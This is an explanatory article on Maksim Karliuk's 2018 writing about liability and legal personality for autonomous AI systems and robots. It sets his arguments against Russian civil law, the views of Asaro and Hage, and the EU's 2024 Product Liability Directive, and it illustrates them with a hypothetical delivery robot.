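# Maksim Karliuk on legal personality and liability for AI systems and robots

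## Who is Maksim Karliuk, and what legal problem did he take up?

Maksim Karliuk is a lawyer whose main field is the law of the Eurasian Economic Union, the economic bloc of Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan that dates from 2015. In 2018, while he was a research fellow in Moscow, he also took up the question of who should be legally responsible when an artificially intelligent machine acting on its own causes harm, and whether the machine itself could be held responsible. He later worked on the ethics of AI at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture.

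The question belongs to liability law, which decides who must pay for a loss or an injury. Its rules developed around people and the things they use. When a thing does damage, a court looks for the person who made it badly, handled it carelessly or had charge of it. A self-driving car, or a program that keeps learning after it is sold, is hard to fit into this scheme because it is somebody's property, yet nobody directs what it does from moment to moment. Lawyers' proposals range from stretching the existing rules to giving robots a legal status of their own, and in 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider such a status. Karliuk wrote a year later, and he surveyed the debate more than he argued for one side.

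### Career

Karliuk earned a degree in international and European law from the Belarusian State University in 2010 and a master's from the College of Europe in Bruges in 2011, according to the biography printed with his *Legal Challenges of the EU-Belarus Relations* (2018). By September 2015 he was a research fellow at the HSE-Skolkovo Institute for Law and Development, part of the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, as listed in his working paper on the Eurasian union (Karliuk, 2015). He still held the post in 2018. The institute's *Our Man of Letters* reports that he defended his doctorate at Ghent University on 14 December, most probably in 2018.

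By then Karliuk was researching both regional integration and the regulatory framework for AI, according to Atlas Corps' *Maksim Karliuk*, an undated profile from a fellowship programme that placed him at the Cato Institute, an American think tank. His next steps are harder to date. The online listing of his *The Eurasian Economic Union* (2017), which was posted in June 2020, gives his affiliation as the London School of Economics but doesn't state his position. In an undated announcement of a conference of the Brussels AI institute FARI, Sockheng Thai introduces him as a programme specialist in social and human sciences at UNESCO in Paris and a member of a European Commission expert group on AI and data in education. The announcement must be later than UNESCO's adoption of its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021.

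Karliuk's scholarly reputation rests on his work on Eurasian integration. His monograph *The Emerging Autonomous Legal Order of the Eurasian Economic Union* (2023) was published by Cambridge University Press. "Autonomous" in the title refers to a legal system that organises and maintains itself, apart from national and international law, and not to machines. In *Fragile Autonomy* (2023), a short summary of the book, Karliuk argues that the union has the beginnings of such a system, but a fragile one, with limits on the independence of its officials and judges. Exaly's *Maksim Karliuk* (2024), an incomplete publication list, has eight entries. Seven concern Eurasian integration or Belarus and the EU, and the eighth is a working document toward a draft of UNESCO's Recommendation.

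Karliuk has published one other journal piece on AI, *Proportionality principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2023), which is about settling conflicts between ethical principles for AI, not legal personality. He notes in it that he is not interpreting UNESCO's Recommendation and that the opinions are his own, not necessarily UNESCO's. He has no known peer-reviewed paper on legal personality for AI systems, and no known publication on AI law from 2024 to 2026.

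### A talk and a policy article

Karliuk's writing on personality and liability consists of two short texts from 2018. The earlier, *The 'Trolley Problem', Autonomous Agents and the Law* (Karliuk, 2018), is a set of nine slides for OpenTalks.AI, a Moscow conference whose organisers posted them on 1 March. The slides quickly cover self-driving cars, the transparency and bias of algorithms, and then liability. They contain headings and fragments, several of them questions, and one list of regulatory options ends with "Robots like robots?" without explanation. They are good evidence of which ideas he was considering but give little indication of how he defended them.

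The later text is a policy article that Karliuk wrote for the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a non-profit body that produces recommendations for Russian ministries and organisations involved in foreign policy. It must date from after late March 2018, since he discusses the AI strategy that French President Macron presented then. Karliuk considers several ways of fitting AI systems into existing law and raises an objection to each. He then reviews what South Korea, France and the EU had done, and ends with a call to keep looking for a balance. He cites the legal literature in footnotes, but the article is a survey for policy readers and does not attempt a full theory.

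RIAC also printed the article in Russian, as pages 49 to 55 of its Working Paper 44/2018, in a run of 350 copies. Karliuk is the only one of the five contributors to the collection, Scheftelowitsch, Karliuk and colleagues' *International and Social Impacts of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2018), who is from a law institute. The Russian version adds no new argument, but it is more exact than the English. In the English, Karliuk warns that most people underestimate the "real level of automation" of AI systems, whereas the Russian word means autonomy. A car wash, for example, is highly automated but not autonomous. The English also omits a question that he asks in the Russian and on the slides, about whose interests should prevail in the development of AI.

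### Persons and liability in law

A reader without legal training needs a few terms before the argument makes sense. Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law, and so to own property, to sue and to be sued. The phrase has nothing to do with character or consciousness. Human beings have legal personality, and so do companies. A company is the standard example of a legal person, meaning a non-human bearer of rights and duties that exists because the law created it. (Karliuk's English text has "legal entity" for the same thing.)

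For example, if a delivery firm's van knocks down a garden wall, the wall's owner can sue the firm and collect the money from its bank account. She cannot sue the van, even though it directly caused the damage, because it has no standing in court, owns nothing and owes nothing.

Liability comes in two main forms. Under fault-based liability, people must pay for harm they cause intentionally or through negligence, which means, roughly, failing to take the care a reasonable person would take against foreseeable dangers. Under strict liability, they must pay whether or not anyone was at fault. Karliuk cites Article 1079 of the Russian Civil Code as an example. It requires people and companies whose activities endanger those around them, such as by using vehicles, to make good the harm unless they prove that it came from force majeure (an overwhelming outside event) or the injured person's own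 intent.

Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless. She must still show that her injury came from a cause the rule covers, and there must still be a person, human or corporate, who can be required to pay.

### What Karliuk means by an autonomous agent

Karliuk introduces liability through the trolley problem, the philosophical puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. He applies it to a self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash, where the choice of victim also raises the legal question of who is responsible afterwards.

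Karliuk calls these machines "autonomous agents". On the slides he defines them as devices or programs that perceive their environment and act so as to maximise their chances of attaining certain aims, which is close to the usual textbook definition of an intelligent agent in computer science. This definition covers trading programs as well as cars because it does not require a body, whereas the European Parliament's definition of a smart robot, which Karliuk reports in the article, requires at least some physical support. Karliuk's definition also does not require the machine to be conscious or to choose its own aims.

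Taken literally, the definition on the slide is much too wide for the problem Karliuk wants to raise, because a system can meet it without learning or escaping human control. A chess program perceives the board and picks the moves most likely to win. A thermostat, on a generous reading, senses the temperature of a room and acts to keep it at 20 degrees. Neither raises a difficult legal question. Karliuk describes the features that do only in the article, which offers no formal definition. There he describes systems that are becoming more autonomous in three respects: they can take on harder tasks, their actions can have larger effects, and people are less and less able to understand, predict or control them. He adds that such systems learn from their own experience and can do things their creators never intended. His legal argument depends on this learning and loss of human control.

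### Two problems for law

Karliuk names two difficulties, in nearly the same words in the talk and the article. The first is that a system that learns from the outside world may act in ways its creators could not have predicted, and he calls predictability "crucial to modern legal approaches". The second is that such a system can act independently and cause an event without being liable for it. His footnotes credit both points to Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, citing an essay on the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby for the first and a 2016 symposium paper on the liability problem for artificial agents for the second.

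Karliuk's own example is the self-driving car, but a smaller, invented case makes the two difficulties easier to separate. Suppose a manufacturer sells a grocer a delivery robot that travels on pavements and learns from its trips which routes are quickest. After some months in one town, the robot has learned to cut across a cycle path just as the lights change. No engineer programmed that behaviour, and it never appeared in testing. The robot then hits a cyclist, who breaks her wrist.

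She sues the manufacturer for negligence. To win, she has to show that a careful manufacturer would have foreseen the danger and guarded against it. The engineers answer that they tested the robot thoroughly and that it learned the manoeuvre later, on the street. If the court accepts that answer as a full defence, nobody was at fault and the cyclist bears her own losses, though she did nothing to cause the accident. The problem Karliuk has in mind is that fault depends on foresight, and a learning system can act in ways its builders could not foresee.

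But Karliuk states this point too broadly. Courts that apply a negligence test commonly require only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact course of the accident. The engineers could not have predicted this habit at this crossing, but they could certainly have predicted that a heavy object moving among cyclists might hit one, and that a machine that learns from traffic might learn something dangerous. Unpredictable behaviour defeats a claim only when no careful maker would have thought of that kind of harm, and Karliuk does not separate that case from the ordinary one. He mentions elsewhere in the article that a manufacturer that cannot tell what its product will do cannot easily estimate what it may have to pay.

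The second problem is that the most direct cause of the cyclist's broken wrist was the robot's own manoeuvre, and the robot is the only participant that cannot be liable to her, because it has no legal personality. This problem would remain even if she did not have to prove negligence. Nobody was steering the robot. The grocer's assistant had loaded it and sent it off, the grocer had bought it in good faith, and the manufacturer had shipped it months earlier, before it developed the habit that caused the accident. If a human courier had carelessly ridden into her, she could have sued the courier and, in many legal systems, the employer as well, since employers are liable for their staff's negligence at work. She cannot sue the grocer on that basis here, because no employee was negligent.

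The two difficulties, unpredictability and lack of supervision, can occur separately. An automatic car park barrier operates with nobody at the controls, but it does the same thing every time, so if it comes down on a car, a court knows where to look for the fault. A program that suggests diagnoses may produce an answer its makers never expected, but a doctor reads it and decides how to treat the patient. Ordinary liability is hardest to apply when a machine is both unpredictable and unsupervised, like the delivery robot.

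The second difficulty is less obviously a problem, since a storm also causes events without being liable for them, and nobody proposes to reform the law because of that. The difference must be the people around the machine. Somebody built the robot, somebody set its aims, and somebody makes money from its deliveries, so it seems wrong to treat the broken wrist as bad luck. In the article, Karliuk says that independent action complicates the task of determining who is responsible. On that reading, lawmakers need a better rule for choosing among the humans and companies involved. His shorter formula, that the agent can act but cannot be liable, allows a more radical reading, in which the gap lies in the machine's legal status and lawmakers might close it by making the machine answerable. In 2018 Karliuk takes both possibilities seriously without committing himself to either.

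## Who should pay when an autonomous system causes harm?

The simplest answers keep the machine's legal status as an object, and lawmakers choose a person who must pay for the harm it does. In the 2018 article, Karliuk considers three such regimes: those for ordinary property, for animals, and for what the Russian Civil Code calls a source of increased danger. He objects to all three, though some of his objections are much stronger than others.

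### Property that moves by itself

Karliuk accepts that lawmakers could start by treating an AI system as property, since it already belongs to somebody and copyright usually protects its code. But unlike most property, such a system may act against the will of its creator or owner. He therefore turns to the example of animals, which are also property and move on their own.

Under Article 137 of the Russian Civil Code, the general rules on property apply to animals. Karliuk infers that if courts treated AI systems the same way, injuries would come under Article 1064, which requires the person who caused the harm to compensate the victim in full. In the English article, Karliuk doesn't say who that person is when a robot did the damage, but in his Russian text he says it is the owner of the autonomous agent.

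Even if the owner is named as the liable party, the victim may go uncompensated, because Article 1064 is a fault-based rule that excuses anyone who proves the harm was not their fault. This is still better for victims than having to prove carelessness themselves. But a grocer who bought a reputable delivery robot, maintained it and followed the instructions could probably prove he was careful, and then the victim would bear her own loss. Karliuk does not discuss this defence, though it seems a more serious weakness in the animal analogy than the objections he raises.

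His first objection is that criminal law does not allow analogy, so a court cannot convict someone by stretching a statute to cover a case its text leaves out. That is true, but it does not affect compensation claims, which belong to civil law.

Karliuk's second, better objection is that the rules on animals are mainly for household pets, which people do not expect to cause harm in normal circumstances. He takes the point from Asaro's *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2016). Asaro explains that someone who keeps a tiger is strictly liable for whatever it does, while ordinary property liability covers domesticated animals. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, illustrates the common-law version with a farmer's pet wolf. If the wolf kills a neighbour's chickens, the farmer pays even if the wolf had always been tame. If the pet is a chihuahua,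 the neighbour generally has to show that the farmer knew this particular dog was dangerous.

Some roboticists have suggested dividing machines in the same way, with the most advanced AI systems on the wild side. (Karliuk's English text attributes the idea to "more developed legal systems", but the Russian refers to more developed systems, meaning the machines, as Asaro does.) Asaro asks how anyone could tell that an AI system is properly domesticated and will stay that way. A wolf cannot turn into a chihuahua, or the reverse. A robot's behaviour can change overnight with a software update, or gradually as it learns, and its owner may not know how far it can change.

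### Sources of increased danger

Article 1079, the strict liability rule for hazardous activities, removes the owner's best defence, which is proof that they took care. The remaining defences are force majeure and the injured person's own intent. Neither would help a grocer whose robot had learnt a dangerous shortcut and hit a pedestrian, because the shortcut is not an overwhelming outside event and the pedestrian did not intend to be hit.

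Karliuk objects that it is hard to say which AI systems count as sources of increased danger, and he compares this with separating domestic animals from wild ones. His own main example, the self-driving car, presents little difficulty because it is a vehicle, and the article names vehicles. The article's list, which also includes high-voltage electricity, atomic energy and explosives, is only illustrative, as Bidyanova (2023) points out, and courts can add to it. Bidyanova also reports an older classification by the jurist O. A. Krasavchikov with a category of biological sources, so Russian lawyers were discussing where living things fit long before the question arose for robots.

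In a 2010 ruling on injury claims, the Russian Supreme Court described a source of increased danger as an activity that is more likely to cause harm because people cannot fully control it. Karliuk describes autonomous agents in almost the same terms, so they fit the category better than he suggests, at least when they are heavy or fast machines. His objection still holds for a small pavement robot that moves at walking pace, and even more for a program with no body. A program that suggests diagnoses may be hard to control, but it is far from obvious that a judge would class it with explosives.

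### Developers, operators and users

Article 1079 makes whoever runs the dangerous thing pay for the harm. Karliuk introduces the question of responsibility with the Mercedes case, where liability would fall on the manufacturer instead. In 2016, Mercedes representatives said the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants' lives first. The German transport ministry replied that making such a choice on the basis of a set of criteria would be unlawful, and that the manufacturer would be liable for injuries.

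Karliuk's slides give the ministry's position in more detail, as three principles. A car should accept damage to property to avoid injuring people. It should never distinguish between people by categories such as age or race. If the human driver takes their hands off the wheel, the manufacturer is liable for a collision. The third is narrower than the article's version, since the manufacturer is liable only when the driver has handed over control. The second does not clearly forbid what Mercedes proposed, because being inside the car is not a category like age or race. The principles come from a draft code, and Karliuk says the ministry was anticipating future regulation.

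The next slide on liability asks whether developers should be strictly liable and briefly lists several difficulties. Nearly all of it had appeared about six weeks earlier, in almost the same wording, in a lecture at the College of Europe by Andrea Renda, who held a chair in digital innovation there. Karliuk had taken his master's degree at the College, but the text of his slides does not name Renda. *The trolley problem and Self-Driving Cars* (Renda, 2018) also has his list of regulatory options, including the unexplained "Robots like robots?". Because of this overlap, the points are weak evidence of Karliuk's own thinking, but they are easier to interpret, since Renda explained several of them in a paper that month.

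Algorithms can put distance between a wrongdoer and the harm. Renda (2018) writes in *Ethics, algorithms and self-driving cars* that a carmaker might blame a crash on a cyberattack or on an event that no computer could have processed. Under strict liability, it would not matter whether the carmaker had been negligent. But the EU's product liability rules at the time, which Renda considers as a possible model, excused a producer if science could not yet have revealed the defect. The phrase "we don't know what we will know" in the slides probably refers to this problem.

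Strict liability also leaves the victim to prove causation. A crash may involve the car's software, a faulty sensor, an outdated map and another vehicle, all supplied by different companies. Both sets of slides call this "distributed responsibility". The problem gets worse when algorithms react to one another, because each program may have done exactly what its developer intended. Renda gives two examples. One is the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, which he attributes to a clash of algorithms. The other is a book called *The Making of a Fly*, whose price on Amazon rose above 23 million dollars because of an unforeseen interaction between algorithms.

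For these cases, Karliuk asks about joint and several liability, which lets the victim claim the whole loss from any one of several responsible parties, who then settle among themselves. Karliuk leaves the question open, while Renda concludes in a lecture that the law needs both this rule and strict liability. Asaro warns that the victim will usually pursue the party with the most money, often a large manufacturer, and that manufacturers who expect this will try to stop customers from modifying their products. That would hurt hobbyists and open-source developers, who are a source of new ideas but often could not pay for an injury themselves.

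### One accident under four rules

A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. A grocer's delivery robot follows a shortcut that it learnt after some months of use, swings round a corner and knocks down a pedestrian, who loses €30,000 in medical costs and wages. The robot's manufacturer, the small developer that supplied its navigation software and the grocer, who operates it, all took reasonable care.

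| Rule | What the pedestrian must show | Who pays the €30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-based liability | One of the three was careless | Nobody, so she bears the loss |
| Article 1079 | The robot injured her and counts as a source of increased danger | The grocer |
| Strict liability of developers | The navigation software caused the injury | The developer |
| Joint and several liability | At least two of the three are liable under some other rule | Whichever of those she chooses |

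If the developer had skipped a test that a careful company would have run, the result in the first row would change and the developer would pay. Under Article 1064, the result for the grocer would be the same as in the first row, but he would have to prove that he had been careful.

Unlike the other rules, joint and several liability matters only once the law has made several parties liable. It mainly affects who bears the risk that one of them cannot pay. Suppose a court holds all three businesses liable, putting the developer's share at 50%, the manufacturer's at 30% and the grocer's at 20%, and the developer then goes bankrupt. If each business owed only its own share, the pedestrian would collect €9,000 from the manufacturer and €6,000 from the grocer, and lose the other €15,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect all €30,000 from the manufacturer. The manufacturer then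 recovers €6,000 from the grocer and bears the other €24,000, unless national law makes the grocer cover part of the bankrupt developer's share.

### Getting the evidence

The table is based on the assumption that the pedestrian can find out what happened inside the robot, which would be difficult without the developer's help. Karliuk asks on an earlier slide, again in wording that Renda had used, whether users and car owners should have a right to understand how an algorithm decides, whether public authorities should be able to inspect algorithms, whether insurers should be able to audit them to set premiums, and whether cars will have black boxes that record events in more detail.

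Inspection and audits happen mostly before an accident. They could show that a developer had ignored a known danger, and they would give insurers some basis for setting a price. A black box is most useful after an accident. It could show, for example, that the robot detected the pedestrian and turned anyway, which would suggest a fault in the software rather than the sensors. But a recording of what a learning system did may not show why, so a black box is likely to be better evidence of causation than of negligence. Karliuk does not choose among these measures. Renda recommends compulsory inspection of automated vehicles' black boxes after an accident.

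### The worry about innovation

Karliuk comes closest to an answer at the end of the article, where he suggests that making programmers or users liable might be more effective than making the systems themselves liable. He adds that this could slow innovation and concludes that the search for a balance must continue. He raises the same worry earlier, about applying the rules for wild animals. The phrase there is "unexpected risks of liability" in the English text, but in the Russian he describes the risks as large and unpredictable.

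Karliuk offers no evidence for the effect, and neither does Asaro, who seems to be the source of the argument. Asaro does explain how it would work. People who face a large and uncertain risk would be less likely to make or use a technology, or would soon go out of business. Only large companies in very profitable fields, such as financial trading or self-driving cars, would stay, and useful products with thinner margins would not appear.

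This is plausible but incomplete as an argument against liability. The pedestrian's €30,000 is lost whatever the rule, and a rule that spares the developer leaves her to pay. If a delivery service can make a profit only because the people it injures bear their own losses, a slower rollout may not be a bad thing. Asaro also describes the opposite danger, that the public may turn against the technology if AI systems injure people and nobody compensates them.

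The argument is stronger when it is about uncertainty. A company can include a known cost in its prices or insure against it, but it cannot easily do either if nobody can estimate how often its product will injure someone. That is a stronger reason to make the risk easier to measure, through audits and shared accident data, or to limit how much a company can owe, than to exempt the company from liability altogether.

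### EU law from December 2026

The European Union has since settled several of these questions for manufacturers and developers in its new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs earlier ones. The new directive explicitly includes software as a product, and it treats anyone who develops a product as its manufacturer. DataGuidance (2024), a legal information service, notes that the preamble counts developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

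A manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product causes harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The victim does not have to prove negligence. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market, but not if the defect is due to software still within its control, including software it can update. The maker of the delivery robot would therefore find it hard to escape liability by arguing that the robot learned the shortcut on the street.

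Most of the worry behind "we don't know what we will know" remains, because the development-risk defence frees a manufacturer from liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. What the company's own engineers knew is irrelevant. The relevant period lasts as long as the product is within the manufacturer's control, so a company that keeps updating its robots cannot rely only on the state of knowledge on the day of sale. Member states may also keep existing national rules that exclude the defence, or introduce new ones for specific categories of products, so the pedestrian's chances could depend on the country where the robot hit her.

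The European Union has also made claims easier to prove. Once the pedestrian presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. The disclosure rule provides some of the access that Karliuk asked about, but only to people who are already in court. The directive does not give insurers a right to audit algorithms or require black boxes.

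When several businesses are liable under the directive, they are jointly and severally liable to the victim. A manufacturer owes the victim the same amount even if someone else contributed to the accident, although it may be able to recover money from that party later. When algorithms clash, courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that can be expected to be used with the one in question. Even so, neither of Renda's examples would lead to a claim. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data outside purely professional use, so a trader who only loses money in a flash crash cannot recover it under the directive.

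The directive partly addresses Asaro's concern about hobbyists. It does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. But someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market is liable as a manufacturer.

The largest gap concerns operators and users. The grocer can be liable under the directive only if he substantially modifies the robot and puts it back into service. Otherwise, a claim against him depends on national law. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims of this kind easier. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the proposal would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume causation.

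The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says the announcement followed a speech in Paris in which US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation of AI, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor. Poland, which then held the presidency of the EU's Council, was still interested in working on it, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Commission approved the withdrawal in July and published it in October, as its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) records. If the robot's manufacturer succeeds with the development-risk defence, the pedestrian may therefore have to sue the grocer under national rules. Where those rules require fault, she could still have to bear the €30,000 herself.

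## Could a robot be a legal person and answer for its own acts?

If nobody behind a robot has to pay for the harm it does, lawmakers could give the robot legal personality and let the victim sue it. In his slides, Karliuk calls this direct liability, meaning that the autonomous agent itself is liable. He presents a case that the law could create such liability, then a serious objection to it.

### Rivers, scriptures and slaves

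Companies are artificial persons, so in principle lawmakers could give robots a similar status. Karliuk adds that the law can grant rights to almost anybody, and he gives two examples with no obvious ability to act. In 2017 New Zealand passed a law giving the Whanganui River the rights, powers and duties of a legal person. In 2000 the Supreme Court of India recognised the Guru Granth Sahib, the main scripture of the Sikhs, as a legal person. He contrasts these with slaves, human beings whom the law treated as property and gave virtually no rights.

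These cases are good evidence against the view that a robot cannot be a legal person by definition, but they are less useful for deciding who answers for harm. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, argue that the legal person in the river cases is strictly an organisation of people who have rights and duties concerning the river, not the river itself. A parliament can abolish that organisation by passing a law, and the river will still exist. The New Zealand act, for instance, provides for two people to act in the river's name. Religious idols in India, which courts there also treat as persons, have human caretakers who go to court for them.

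So lawmakers could create a legal person connected with a robot and appoint people to run it. But the river and the scripture are not precedents for a legal person that answers for its own conduct without anyone acting for it.

Slavery is an awkward precedent too. Alexander and colleagues describe it as a hybrid status, in which the law treated people as persons in some respects and objects in others, and they argue that this made the law deeply incoherent. Karliuk mentions slaves in the article only to show that the law can restrict rights. But in his slides he also lists "Robots = slaves" as an option for regulating liability, without explaining what that would involve.

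### Liability without free will

Karliuk next compares robots with ordinary companies. Courts hold companies liable for damage, and in some countries for crimes, without deciding whether a company has free will or can act deliberately. He concludes that robots do not need intention or free will either.

This is plainly right for compensation wherever liability is strict. Criminal liability is harder, because many crimes require intent, and a court that convicts a company has often found that intent in one of its managers.

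On the slides, Karliuk reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. He lists intention and freedom of will as the "alleged" differences between humans and autonomous agents. His solution is to treat both as things we attribute to each other rather than as "things in reality". On this view, we could attribute intentions to a robot much as we do to a person.

The slide does not name a source, but the argument matches one made by Jaap Hage, a professor at Maastricht University. Karliuk cites Hage's *Theoretical foundations for the responsibility of autonomous agents* (2017) in discussing direct liability. Hage's article is also available in Turkish as *Otonom Aktörlerin Sorumluluğunun Teorik Temelleri* (2021).

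The usual reason for treating people and machines differently is that people act intentionally and of their own free will. Hage grants for the sake of argument that machines lack intentions and free will, but doubts that this affects what happens physically. When someone pushes a cyclist, the arm's movement has physical causes, and Hage sees no evidence that the conscious experience of intending to push also helps to cause it. Some brain states may correspond to intentions and help to cause the movement, but a machine's movements also have physical causes.

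He then distinguishes two views of intention. On the realist view, intentions exist independently of what anyone thinks about them, as a house does. On the attributive view, which Hage prefers, people ascribe intentions to themselves because of how they experience their own actions, and to others by analogy. He thinks responsibility works in the same way. People discover facts about what happened and ascribe responsibility because of them, rather than discovering responsibility itself as a walker might discover a pond in a forest. They already ascribe it to organisations, so Hage sees nothing to stop them from ascribing it to autonomous agents.

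This argument removes an obstacle to direct liability but gives no reason to impose it. Hage counts "smart" thermostats among autonomous systems, and he says that people could in theory ascribe agency to anything. He therefore asks whether ascribing it is desirable. He thinks people should be liable when holding them liable has good consequences, and he applies the same test to machines. In an earlier version, *Should Autonomous Agents Be Liable for What They Do?* (2016), Hage gave a "guardedly affirmative" answer, that they sometimes should be, depending on the circumstances.

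That test will often be harder for machines to pass than for people. The prospect of paying damages makes people more careful because they want to keep their money. It would not have this effect on a delivery robot unless an engineer had designed the robot to respond to it. The attributive view also does not make every ascription equally reasonable. A judge who decides that a driver meant to hit someone relies on evidence, such as an earlier threat, and can be wrong. Someone could accept everything Hage says about intention and still think that the ordinary standards for ascribing it do not fit a delivery robot.

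### The people behind a company

Karliuk objects to the comparison with companies. Citing a 2017 article by Brożek and Jakubiec, he says that legal persons help courts to do justice quickly and effectively, but that a company's acts always come from a person or a group of people, even if nobody can establish exactly who. He adds, citing a 1996 article by Khanna, that a company is criminally liable only if the individual who broke the law on its behalf has been identified. The acts of an AI system will not necessarily come from an individual.

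This is a good objection, because it explains why a company can answer for its acts without having free will. Suppose a manager at a bus company decides to skip the brake inspections, and a bus crashes. The court can treat the manager's decision as the company's own, so it doesn't need to ask whether the company has a mind. A court can't do the same for a robot if no human decision lies behind what the robot did.

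However, the claim is weaker in the Russian text than in the English. In the Russian, the acts of an AI system need not trace back *directly* to the acts of a human. In the example of the delivery robot and its shortcut, the accident still traces back indirectly to the manufacturer's decision to sell a machine that would go on learning and the grocer's decision to use it. A reader of the English might conclude that there is nobody behind the robot at all. The Russian claim is easier to defend, but it also makes robots look more like companies, whose acts can result from many small decisions by people who never met.

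Karliuk's statement about criminal liability is too general. Some countries hold a company liable only if an individual offender is identified, but others do not. Under Article 102 of the Swiss Criminal Code, a company can be liable for an offence committed in the course of its business if poor organisation makes it impossible to attribute the offence to a particular person. In the United Kingdom, under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a court can convict a company for a gross failure in how its senior managers ran its activities, without proof that any one manager was guilty of manslaughter.

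These laws do not defeat his broader objection. In both cases, the failure lies in how people organised or managed the company. A company can be guilty when no individual is, but it still acts through people. Making a robot liable for conduct that no human chose would go further than company law does.

### What Karliuk concludes

In the English article, Karliuk says it remains an open question whether direct liability is necessary or desirable, "at least at the present stage". In the sentence before, he reports the view that "There are no fundamental reasons why autonomous systems should not be legally liable", introducing it with "According to this line of thought" and referring to Hage in a footnote. The web page also displays this sentence as a highlighted quotation without the introductory words, so readers could easily think that Karliuk supports direct liability.

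Karliuk himself says that legal personality reflects what a society considers important, and that rethinking the place of autonomous systems "among us" could have a transformational effect. This treats personality as a kind of social recognition, which doesn't fit his river example very well. Alexander and colleagues say that laws that make rivers legal persons are mainly meant to give indigenous groups a legal structure that suits their culture better than ownership does, rather than to admit rivers to the moral community.

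Karliuk ends with a story from Ugo Pagallo's book *The Laws of Robots* (2013), in which the authorities in 17th-century Russia exiled an animal to Siberia for what it had done. The English text has "goats", but the Russian has a single he-goat. Karliuk does not say what the offence was. He argues that lawmakers can avoid such absurdities if they first ask what they want from AI and whether a given rule would achieve it.

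The goat is a useful test of Hage's argument. People could and did ascribe guilt to the animal, but exile could not teach it that it had done wrong or pay for any damage, and probably would not deter other goats. Switching off a delivery robot after an accident would at least stop that machine from repeating its mistake. Calling this a punishment would add nothing, and an injured pedestrian would still have medical bills to pay.

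### What would a robot pay with?

Karliuk does not ask where a liable robot would get the money. Two other Russian lawyers raised the question in the same year. They were Gadis Gadzhiev, a judge of Russia's Constitutional Court, and Elena Voinikanis, who worked at the same research institute as Karliuk. In *Could Robot be a Legal Subject?* (2018), they argue that the point of making a robot a legal person would be to distribute liability more effectively. If the robot cannot compensate anyone, they say, it is doubtful that it needs personality.

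They suggest that the robot could have its own money, built up in various ways, including through insurance. Suppose that the delivery robot is a legal person and the grocer pays 50 cents into its fund for every delivery. After 24,000 deliveries, the fund contains €12,000. The robot then knocks down the pedestrian, who loses €30,000. She sues the robot and wins, but she collects only the €12,000 in the fund, which leaves her €18,000 short.

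Whether she is better off depends on the rule that the robot's liability replaces. The fund helps her if she would otherwise have received nothing, as would happen under a fault-based rule if everyone had been careful. But if the grocer would have owed her the full €30,000 under the Russian rule on sources of increased danger, making the robot liable in his place would cost her €18,000. He would also have a reason to keep the fund small.

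Lawmakers could instead make the robot liable in addition to the grocer. She would then recover everything, but the robot's personality would add very little, since the grocer could have set aside the same €12,000 without it. Compulsory insurance could also cover the whole loss, but it doesn't require personality either. Somebody other than the robot would have to pay the premiums, and the law can require owners to insure a machine that is only property, as it commonly does with cars.

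An earlier Russian proposal mostly avoided the problem. In late 2016, lawyers at the St Petersburg office of the firm Dentons drafted amendments to the Civil Code, which V. V. Arkhipov and V. B. Naumov discussed in a 2017 article. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis report that the draft would have given legal capacity to "robot-agents", robots designed to take part in transactions, once their model was registered. This would have helped them make contracts. The rules on companies or those on property would have applied by analogy, depending on the robot's role. But the owner and the possessor would generally have been liable for what the robot did, so people it harmed would not usually have had to rely on the robot's own assets for compensation.

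Karliuk also cites Arkhipov and Naumov for the suggestion that lawmakers could apply company rules to robots. According to Uvarkin's (2026) article on the autonomy of persons and AI systems, they saw a difficulty in this because a company is purely an intellectual construction, whereas a robot is a program built into a thing that somebody can own.

### Arguments for and against personality

Gadzhiev and Voinikanis treat personality as a practical question. They point out that the Latin *persona* meant a mask, and that Roman lawyers used it for a role in law, not for the human being who had that role. They also quote the American jurist Bryant Smith, who wrote in 1928 that ships were treated as legal persons to control their owners and other people, not to change how the ships behaved. On this approach, lawmakers should weigh the benefits and drawbacks, and a robot's inner life doesn't settle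 the question. If the need arises, Gadzhiev and Voinikanis would consider making robots a special kind of legal person, or "quasi-subjects" to which the law applies similar rules.

Gennady Uvarkin, a lawyer in Moscow, rejects this. He argues that a subject of law must have a will of its own, with its own aims and interests. An AI system may choose its own methods, but it pursues a task set by someone else. His example is a pair of Facebook chatbots that developed their own language in 2017 while negotiating with each other. He says that refusing to negotiate would have been a sign of autonomy, but they did not refuse. This is a weak test, since chatbots now routinely refuse requests. Uvarkin could reply that their developers trained them to do so, but then the test depends on where the refusal came from, and people also get many of their aims from their upbringing.

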